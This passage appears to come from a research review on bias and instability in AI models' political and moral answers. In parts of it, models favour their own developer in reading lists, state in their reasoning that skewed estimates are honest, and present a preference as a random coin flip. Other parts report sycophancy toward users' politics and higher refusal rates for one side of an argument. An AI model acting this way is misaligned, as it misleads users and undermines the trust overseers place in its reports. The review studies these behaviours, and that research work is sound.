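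The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. At full strength, the push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which had to be excluded. A half-strength push shifted its replies the same way and left 96% of them usable. Deleting the relevant direction, instead of pushing along it, changed nothing. The researchers think this is because the model stores the information in several places, but the result also leaves open how much the model relies on that direction in normal use. The probe may partly detect a general assistant-like manner rather than agreement.

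The questions were all in English, each type of request had one fixed wording, and the user always said which way they leaned. Replies to users who don't state a lean might be more or less even. No human had checked the AI judges' scores, and the study didn't measure whether any reader changed their mind.

### Which arguments get the space

A judge scoring net support may give a zero to a two-sided reply that treats one side slightly better. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, measured emphasis directly. They put 28 debate questions to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Kimi K3, and compared the replies with a ready-made list of 243 arguments for and against positions such as abolishing capital punishment.

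The researchers recorded which arguments a reply included, how many words it gave each one, which came first, and whether it raised any only to dismiss them. They also limited replies to 50, 100, 150 or 200 words to see which arguments each model kept. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model included more than 58.4% of the listed arguments, so every reply involved some selection.

All eight models gave more space and higher priority to arguments for personal freedom than to arguments for authority, and to left-wing economic arguments than to right-wing ones. On the social questions, 62.5% of replies opened with an argument for personal freedom. Replies that opened with an argument for authority dismissed it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for replies that opened with an argument for personal freedom.

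An average lean doesn't predict every reply. One 200-word answer from Grok 4 on capital punishment mentioned both sides but dismissed two arguments for abolition. Only nine of the 28 topics concerned economics, so the economic result is less secure. More importantly, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan didn't judge the quality of the arguments. If the evidence that the death penalty deters murder is weak, a careful reply should give deterrence less room, and equal space would be false balance. The measure shows that replies containing both sides can favour one of them, but it can't distinguish a political lean from good judgement about the evidence, and it doesn't show how the emphasis affects readers.

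### More caveats on one side

Caveats can also tilt a text. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. The passages on each topic included some for a position, some against it and some neutral. An AI judge then rated how heavily the one-sided passages hedged, from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (the most).

Models hedged the case against more heavily than the case for in every language, by 0.43 points on average. The gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.71, and in English and German it was about 1.6 times the average. Models also refused 2.86 times as often when asked to write the case against, though three of the 11 models accounted for most of those refusals.

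Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Requests for a supporting passage used phrases such as "in favor of" and "defending", whereas some requests for an opposing passage used "questioning", which invites more tentative writing. The positions also included democratic governance and medical services, and adding caveats to an argument against democracy isn't necessarily unfair. The opposing side isn't always the conservative one, since the positions included security measures and defence operations as well as gender policies. With this uneven hedging, critics of a position tend to get a weaker case than its supporters, whatever their politics.

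This seems to contradict the finding that six models argue either side at full strength. The two studies used different models and wording, and their scales measure different things. A passage can support its side fully and still contain more caveats than the passage arguing the other side.

The neutral passages are more relevant to balanced answers. For each model, language and topic, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the model's supporting passages from its opposing ones, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between the two. On all 14 topics, that position varied more between languages than between models, typically by a factor of 3.4. A model asked for neutral text about democracy can therefore write something closer to the supporters' case in one language than in another.

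The wording of the request mattered even more, with about 88% of all the variation coming from differences between prompts on the same topic, to the same model and in the same language. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one set of translations, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of their phrasing. But if rewording a request changes the "neutral" text this much, training doesn't give a model a single midpoint that users can rely on.

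### Neutral when answering, decided when judging

Another way to look for a hidden lean is to have a model judge arguments as well as answer questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in both roles on questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, they compared two short arguments for opposite answers, both written by another copy of the same model, and could declare a tie.

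All five models were less neutral when they compared arguments than when they answered questions themselves. A model might call a question debatable but then prefer one side's argument. When judging, for example, models favoured watching sport on television because it was more convenient. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that current training may produce only a "facade of neutrality".

Part of the change has a more innocent explanation. The judges had instructions to consider qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, and someone can find one essay better argued without accepting its conclusion. When judges scored the arguments separately, they often gave two well-written ones the same mark. The test's format also accounted for some of the neutral answers. GPT-4o often picked a side when the researchers removed the option of calling a question debatable.

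The models, which also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, are now old, but the result still matters wherever AI judges rank replies for training. A judge that favors one side of a dispute could pass that preference on to the model being trained, even if the judge calls the question debatable when asked directly.

### A reading list that favours the company

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model's preferences affect an answer against the user's wishes. One of its tests gives a clear, nonpolitical example of a tilted list. The user has an interesting research job at one AI company and an offer from another, with higher pay and a small team to lead but duller work. The user doesn't ask which to choose, only for the names of relevant research papers and a two-sentence summary of each.

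The researchers swapped the names of the companies and left everything else the same. One paper that models often listed argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer look more attractive. Claude Fable 5 included it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. On a scale from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave), an AI judge also gave the model's summaries of the paper an average of 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the user already worked there.

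All the Claude models in this test favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Every paper on such a list could be real and every summary defensible, so a reader could detect the bias only by comparing many replies.

Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6.1% when the user already worked there. The other models did so less than 1% of the time.

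OpenAI once approved a reply in which a model pressed to pick a side flips an imaginary coin. In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two weekend activities, and compared the choices with how highly each model had rated the activities in a separate conversation. For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82, so its "random" choice was usually the activity it rated higher. When the model could use a clock as a source of chance, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often read the time first and made up the rule afterwards. With a tool that flipped a real coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. An imaginary coin may therefore give the user the model's preference while presenting it as chance, though nobody has run this test on political questions.

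The effects involving the model's own company were small, and the team developed most of the tests on Claude models, which makes comparisons between companies unfair. A model that shows no bias towards its developer may just have no preference for it. Loyalty to a company is also different from an opinion on abortion. Steering through the choice of what to list is still possible on moral questions, because a list of arguments about abortion leaves as much room for selection as a list of papers about careers.

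### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterm elections

Most of these tests sent questions directly to a model with no record of earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit of real accounts. In the last four days before the American midterm elections, 160 people in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension ask their own ChatGPT accounts political questions. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

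Two AI judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, its answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Their tone and sources hardly changed, so the shift seems to have come from what they emphasised.

The audit therefore supports the idea that an answer can lean without giving a verdict, but the lean followed the user's politics, not ChatGPT's. This is a mild form of sycophancy, closer to ask influence than to own influence. Switching memory on increased the difference between answers by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The Center for Information Technology Policy calls the analysis preliminary, and the results don't show whether the slant affected anyone's vote.

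### Would telling users help?

*Advising or Convincing?* recommends disclosure, meaning that a model should tell users when its own position is shaping its advice. An invented example shows what this could look like at the end of a balanced reply on student debt:

> I've tried to cover both sides fairly, but when people make me choose, I usually oppose cancellation. That may have affected which points I included, so you may want to check whether I've given the case for cancellation enough space.

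If the model states its leaning in a note, the user knows what to look for, but the model has also revealed the view it was supposed to withhold. A company that fears one opinion reaching a billion people would spread that opinion by adding such a note to every reply. It could instead use a vaguer note, saying only that the model has a leaning that may affect the answer.

Experiments disagree about whether such notes reduce a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner,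 but they were about as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to repair the relationship. The banner may have had a slight effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a much more encouraging result. They had chatbots argue with 3,208 Americans about housing and other political issues. A short warning beforehand, saying that developers or others can prompt AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively, cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%. Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect. If that holds for ordinary replies, the vaguer note could work as well as the full one, and a company wouldn't have to reveal the verdict.

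The difference in subject may explain the conflicting results. People probably find it easier to resist an argument about zoning than to resist being told they behaved well in a quarrel. Neither experiment tested a balanced reply with a slight tilt. One chatbot was instructed to flatter and the other to persuade, so users had something obvious to notice. A warning may be less effective when the reply looks fair and its only fault is a missing argument.

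Disclosure can also make people resist good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to stay truthful and argued for the view that most academic economists hold. When people first read that it was biased against their party, it persuaded them 28% less, and they wrote more and argued back more. Such resistance is useful if the model is wrong, but here it left more people with the misconception. A note about a model's leaning on student debt could likewise lead readers to dismiss its accurate figures on who would gain.

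A model also can't disclose a leaning it doesn't know it has. In another test by Betley and colleagues, the user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they landed on that side, while stating in their reasoning that the estimate was honest. The researchers suggest that the models may be unable to detect their own bias. If so, asking a model to disclose its leanings would produce some false denials that sound sincere.

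Companies could run forced choices and discussions on hundreds of questions, as *Advising or Convincing?* did, and publish each model's influence by subject, instead of relying on the model's own account. Users could then learn, for example, that a model influences people more on moral dilemmas than on tax policy, without being told its position on either.

Users can also work around a lean. Since all six models argued either side at almost full strength on request, someone who suspects that a balanced reply on student debt leans one way can ask for the best case for cancellation in one new conversation and the best case against it in another. Any argument that appears there but not in the balanced reply is worth asking about.

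## How people judge balanced and opinionated answers

Most users judge the reply they get, and few will open several new conversations to find out which way a model leans. A company whose replies annoy users may lose them to a competitor.

### What people say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an international survey, 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, the most common request. The trait they most often rejected was influence over users' opinions, a category that included bias, with about 18% objecting to it. These figures don't settle whether a model should give verdicts, because one person may want a truthful model to say which policy is better, while another would count that as influence.

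In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts for which the ideal reply is a matter of opinion. A GPT-5 model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about objectivity, but people and the model diverged in some areas, including political content.

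The 80% figure is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may partly have favoured replies that people tend to like.

Participants also rated criteria for a good reply and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) prints the criteria for a question about whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, would help the US economy. On average, people negatively rated the criterion that a reply should take "a clear, one‑sided stance" instead of giving a balanced summary. They wanted arguments for and against, so that users could draw their own conclusion. One participant asked for neutrality "unless there is overwhelming evidence", and another wanted the reply to go through the positives and negatives to reach a conclusion.

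They also wanted more than a list. The researchers condensed the criteria into four:

- cite evidence from real trials and academic studies
- give thorough pros and cons
- discuss how the payment would affect people's incentive to work
- don't imply that poorer people are lazy

A bare list of considerations contains no evidence, and a line saying that critics of a basic income worry about work incentives is hardly a discussion of those incentives. People may care less about evidence on abortion than on basic income, however, because the effect of a basic income on the economy is largely a factual matter.

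### How maximum equal approval works

The answers people say they want in a survey may differ from the ones they like when they read them. Stray and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with PARETO, a large collection of ratings of political answers. They count a reply as neutral if it achieves maximum equal approval, which depends on how much people on each side approve of the reply. The OvertonScore instead counts the viewpoints a reply covers.

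The calculation first removes any reply if there is another reply that one side approves of more and the other side approves of at least as much. Economists call the remaining replies the Pareto frontier. The calculation then picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

These invented scores for replies on student debt run from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Supporters of cancellation | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
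|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for cancellation | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Presents both sides | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The two groups approve of the refusal equally, but the first step removes it because both groups prefer the two-sided reply. Of the three replies that remain, the two-sided reply has the smallest gap in approval. A reply that took a position would also count as neutral under this definition if it won high and equal approval from both groups.

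### What 7,434 people thought

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American issues on which people disagree mainly about values, including gun control, abortion and student debt. They took ten questions on each issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from neutral to highly charged. Each question got eight replies, 1,600 in total. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for the policy, one against it and one balanced.

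The 7,434 participants each read four replies on different issues, without knowing which model had written them. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives average approval across all 20 issues.

| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
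|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Approval of the balanced reply was less than 10% below approval of a reply that took the reader's own side, and it differed by less than 5% on average between the two sides. The balanced reply came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of reply did so on more than 15%. On the statement "This AI response is fair", it scored at most about 2% lower than a reply that agreed with the reader.

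Some losses were much larger than the averages. On abortion, the balanced reply lost 26% among people who wanted it to be illegal in most or all cases. On shifting police funding to social services, it lost 14% among people on the liberal side. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

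Earlier evidence also suggests that neutral replies can appeal to people who distrust a model's politics. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who had 10,007 Americans compare replies from 24 models. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, the replies expressed more ambivalence, users saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

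### What approval does and doesn't show

PARETO's balanced replies were close to a bare list of arguments. They were at most 150 words long, with a short paragraph for each side and a brief closing on trade-offs. GPT-5.4 had to connect the closing to the user's question, so some replies may have done slightly more than list arguments. But its instructions didn't require it to weigh the arguments or say what the answer depended on.

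The result may mean that people don't mind vacuous balance, or that the study couldn't detect whether they did. Participants read a stranger's question and imagined that an AI had answered it. Unlike the school governor who has to vote on a phone ban, they had no decision to make, so a reply that left the decision open had no consequences for them.

The statements they rated covered approval, fairness, bias, the quality of the summary, whether the reply included their view, trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. None were about whether the reply had taught them anything or would help them decide. People who agreed with one favourable statement also tended to agree with the others, so the ratings probably measure a general liking for the reply.

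PARETO's one-sided replies were also advocacy rather than verdicts, because GPT-5.4 had to state one side's arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. PARETO didn't include an informative balanced reply to compare with the short one either. It therefore shows that people like a short two-sided reply almost as much as one that argues for their own side, but not whether they would prefer a careful verdict to either.

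Balanced replies also have only a modest advantage over models' ordinary replies. Averaged across both sides, the balanced reply scored about 0.69 and Claude's ordinary reply 0.67. People on the liberal side slightly preferred GPT-5.4's ordinary replies to its balanced ones.

Stray and colleagues care most about whether opposing camps would trust the same source, and approval is still a reasonable measure of that. Readers who approved of a reply were more likely to say they could trust the AI and would use it again. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that fears losing partisan users by refusing to take their side.

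### Did anyone complain about not getting an answer?

Participants also wrote what they liked or disliked about each reply. Stray and colleagues took the comments from people who rated a reply very high or very low and had an AI model sort them by reason. The table shows the share of comments in each group that mentioned each reason.

| Reason | Ordinary replies | One-sided replies | Balanced replies |
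|---|---|---|---|
| Liked: balanced presentation | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Liked: takes a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Liked: supports claims with evidence | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Disliked: fails to answer or misreads the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Disliked: generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Disliked: unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disliked: false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Some people wanted an answer. One participant liked that Grok stated its position on gun control immediately and didn't sugar-coat it. The readers who disliked balanced replies also complained more often that these were generic, unclear or didn't answer the question.

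But only 4% of the ratings for balanced replies, roughly 150 of some 3,700, were low enough to count. If 18% of the readers who gave those ratings called the reply generic, that is fewer than 30 people.

That small number doesn't prove that everyone else was satisfied. About 42% of the ratings for balanced replies were high enough for the analysis of likes, so more than half fell in the middle, and nobody counted the reasons for those. An empty answer seems more likely to leave a reader lukewarm than angry, so complaints about emptiness could be most common in that middle group. The AI that sorted the comments also made mistakes. It recorded 9% of the favourable comments on balanced replies as praise for taking a stance, although the model writing those replies had been told not to take one.

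### People like assistants that agree with them

Readers in PARETO gave their highest ratings to replies that took their own side, and the same preference appears in live conversations. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK talked to a GPT-5 assistant for three to five minutes. The assistant was randomly assigned to argue for or against positions such as higher taxes on the rich and quotas for women in leadership. People found the assistant more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion.

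Participants also found an assistant that agreed with them more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to one that disagreed. People's sense of being persuaded is therefore a poor guide to whether they were. Part of the movement could be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong answer once often give a milder one the next time, even without a conversation. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. Every assistant also took a side, so the results don't show how a balanced one would have compared.

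A November 2026 experiment found that people were less satisfied with an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini than with the ordinary model, and trusted it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, content moderation and single-use plastics. Each person talked to the ordinary model, the objective version, or one of two versions that flattered users to different degrees. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. People also found it less respectful than the other three versions.

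The "objective" assistant had instructions to correct mistakes directly, skip unnecessary praise and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The result therefore suggests that candour can lower user ratings, but it isn't evidence that people dislike neutral answers. A model that gives a verdict and defends it may get lower ratings than one that only lists considerations, because a bare list doesn't contradict anyone.

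People may have disliked the assistant's blunt manner more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the two. They also found that the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one test, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. Making the ordinary model more flattering didn't raise its ratings significantly.

People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of the discussions, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. With about 50 people per assistant, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary model, though the evidence for this difference was weaker after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Losing some confidence isn't necessarily bad, since someone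 who has just heard a good objection should often be less sure.

### How far AI advice changes moral judgements

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early experiment, found that ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and that they underestimated how much. The advice was inconsistent, so the direction in which it swayed them was close to chance. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) tested 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice had a similar effect to an expert's. People were harder to sway on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

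More recent work suggests that giving reasons doesn't necessarily protect people from a bad verdict, although defenders of verdicts say that reasons let users check the conclusion. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

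Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that favored whatever produced the best overall consequences. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of them, then measured how strongly each person leaned towards each way of reasoning.

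Immediately after the session, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned towards rules more than the other group did, by 0.90 standard deviations. Two weeks later the difference was 0.53. For reasoning from consequences, the difference was 0.98 at first and 0.73 two weeks later. These effects are large for a single session. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered conclusions without learning to apply a principle. In a second experiment, though, the shift extended to people's views on social and political policies.

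Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied a chatbot secretly instructed to change people's minds. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. About two weeks later, they were 4.7 for the acts it had argued were worse and 7.0 for those it had argued were less bad.

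The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so any drift towards the middle that it didn't cause would also look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out such drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

Conversations with the neutral chatbot didn't change people's ratings, but that chatbot had instructions to avoid morality altogether. The result may not apply to balanced answers, which do discuss the moral question and can favour one side without the reader noticing. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes even though nobody had intended to persuade them.

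These experiments therefore can't show how much a company reduces its chatbot's influence by having it withhold verdicts. Most of the chatbots argued for a position the researchers had chosen, which is closer to persuasion than to giving a verdict. A fairer test would give people the same dilemma with a bare list of considerations, an informative balanced reply or a careful verdict. Researchers could then compare how far each group's opinions moved, and how well its members explained their decisions and judged a new case on their own.

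## Whether models' moral verdicts are stable enough to give

Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people even though it was inconsistent. If a model's verdict still depends on how someone words a question, two people with the same problem could get opposite advice, and both might follow it. In 2026 several teams tested whether verdicts depend on wording by rewording moral questions without changing the facts.

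### "Should" and "should not"

A simple test of whether a model's verdict is stable is to reverse the question. Elkins and Chun did this with 16 models and 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (January 2026). In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree that he should rob the store and, in a separate conversation, that he should not.

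A model with a settled view that agrees with "should" 30% of the time ought to agree with "should not" about 70% of the time, so that the two figures add up to 100%. These are the averages over all 14 dilemmas:

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

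The small models mostly disagreed with whatever statement they were given. The US models came fairly close to 100% on average, but their results varied widely. For example, they agreed 40% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he should not.

Newer models didn't reliably do better. Elkins and Chun also used two longer wordings, such as saving the daughter even if it means robbing the store, and measured each model's largest swing across all four wordings. GPT-5.1 swung by 18 percentage points and its successor, GPT-5.2, by 37, although the margins of error overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 swung by 71 points. Reasoning before answering seemed to help, since Grok 4.1 swung by 20 points with reasoning and 47 without it.

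Much of the trouble came from the forced format, which made models choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons. Two people read 198 of the replies and found that 39 of the 102 counted as support for the action didn't really support it. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the action. By the readers' count, support was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a much smaller gap than on the robbery. That count pools all the models, so shifts in opposite directions could partly cancel out.

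### Separating the answer from the word "yes"

A model may answer "no" because it opposes something, because it tends to write "no", or because "no" was the last option listed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes by varying each one while keeping the dilemma the same, using 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million trials.

Suppose the dilemma is about assisted dying, and a model has to say yes or no to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?" The bias is a subtraction:

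bias = how often the model backs the action when "yes" backs it − how often it backs the action when "no" backs it

If a model backs assisted dying 30% of the time when asked if it approves and 80% of the time when asked if it opposes, its bias is 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5. A model with a bias of −1 would answer "no" to both questions every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off scored −0.91, though some of its answers were unusable. About −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options. Turning thinking on moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

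The newest models weren't the least biased here either. Claude Opus 5 still showed several of these biases with thinking off, but all of them were small at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary reversed question, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favoured whichever answer approved of the statement in the question, by 0.42. That result depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the figure fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

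The strongest support for giving verdicts came when Huang dropped the answer options and asked models to state in their own words what they would do. They committed to a course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Their decisions closely followed the ratings they had given the same actions on a numerical scale, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So on these dilemmas, the models had fairly steady positions that the yes-or-no format distorted. But Huang never changed the stories themselves, and the models may have been trained on these well-known dilemmas.

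### Retelling the same story

Users tell their own side of a story, and two people can describe the same quarrel very differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) reports how often four AI models changed their verdicts on a conflict after another model rewrote the account of it. The 2,939 original accounts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

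Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. The models changed their verdicts about as often when asked the same question again. Rewriting the account from another point of view, for instance by replacing "I" with "the main person", changed 24.3%. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten accounts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, although a retelling can still subtly change how responsible someone seems.

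The format mattered at least as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, with no instructions, 55% changed, though some of that may come from the difficulty of sorting free replies into categories. Of these replies, 21% gave no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Huang's models nearly always took a position because the prompt asked for a decision. A user who tells a story without clearly asking for a judgement may get sympathy and practical tips instead.

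The four models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Four models built to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

Material unrelated to the dilemma can also affect the verdict. In February, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three small models for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by putting a short, unrelated story before each dilemma. In one of the unpleasant stories, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They took the idea from experiments on people, some of which found that shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells.

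In cases with a clearly better option, the stories moved GPT-4.1's probability of choosing it by at most 1.4 percentage points. In difficult cases, they moved its choices by 10 to 11 points on average. In a separate test, where everyday actions had to be judged good, acceptable or wrong, the probability GPT-4.1 gave to "wrong" rose from 55% to 87% after an unpleasant story. The small models usually shifted more, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

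Shaw and colleagues didn't test newer models. They also measured the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers, so their results don't show whether written replies would have changed. But the answer options were the same with and without the stories, so the forced format alone can't explain the change.

### Newer models, and close cases

Two later studies of newer models seem to disagree. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the dilemmas, with thinking on or off. Ten dilemmas are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is encouraging.

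In September, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reported a much worse result from testing nine models as agents that had to act. In one scenario, a customer of a financial company asks what the company does with personal data. The agent can answer directly or follow an instruction to send a link to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways and ran each version 100 times. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one scenario changed how often the agent took a given action by more than 50 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest shift was 99 points, from almost never taking the action to almost always taking it.

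Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well in the May test, so the results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Libert and colleagues looked for the worst shift in scenarios built around conflicting instructions, whereas the May study counted typical verdicts. There were also only three agent scenarios. Still, the agents acted by using a tool rather than writing "yes" or "no", so a preference for one of those words can't explain their behaviour.

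Verdicts tend to be least stable when a case is close. Huang found that yes-no bias was largest where a model's ratings of the two options were nearly equal, and disappeared where the model clearly preferred one. In the Reddit accounts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time after a rewrite, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. A contested question isn't always close for a model, which may give the same verdict however someone asks it. Researchers can check this for each question separately, but an average over hundreds of dilemmas won't show it.

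### Why good ratings don't settle the matter

People often rate models' moral advice highly. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two studies that compared models' advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. In one, students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's. In the other, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

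The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had considered long and seriously. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the GPT-4 study, said that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its delivery. Readers can therefore rate bad advice highly because it is well written.

Ratings also can't detect the instability that the 2026 tests found, because each rater sees only one answer to one wording of a letter. If a slightly different letter had produced an equally well-argued answer with the opposite advice, raters might have admired that too. In *MoReBench*, philosophers' arguments for opposite conclusions received almost the same score.

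Zhu and Lazar's 2026 comparison of models with philosophers has a similar limit, because a model can name the right considerations and still reach the wrong verdict.

### Hard choices with the same answer every time

Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, researchers at Harvard, worried that models' verdicts varied too little. In *Crocodile Tears* (2025), they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 on tragic trade-offs, in which someone has to sacrifice one deeply held value for another. They ran each model 15 times in April 2025. In one trade-off, the head of a company can afford either to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

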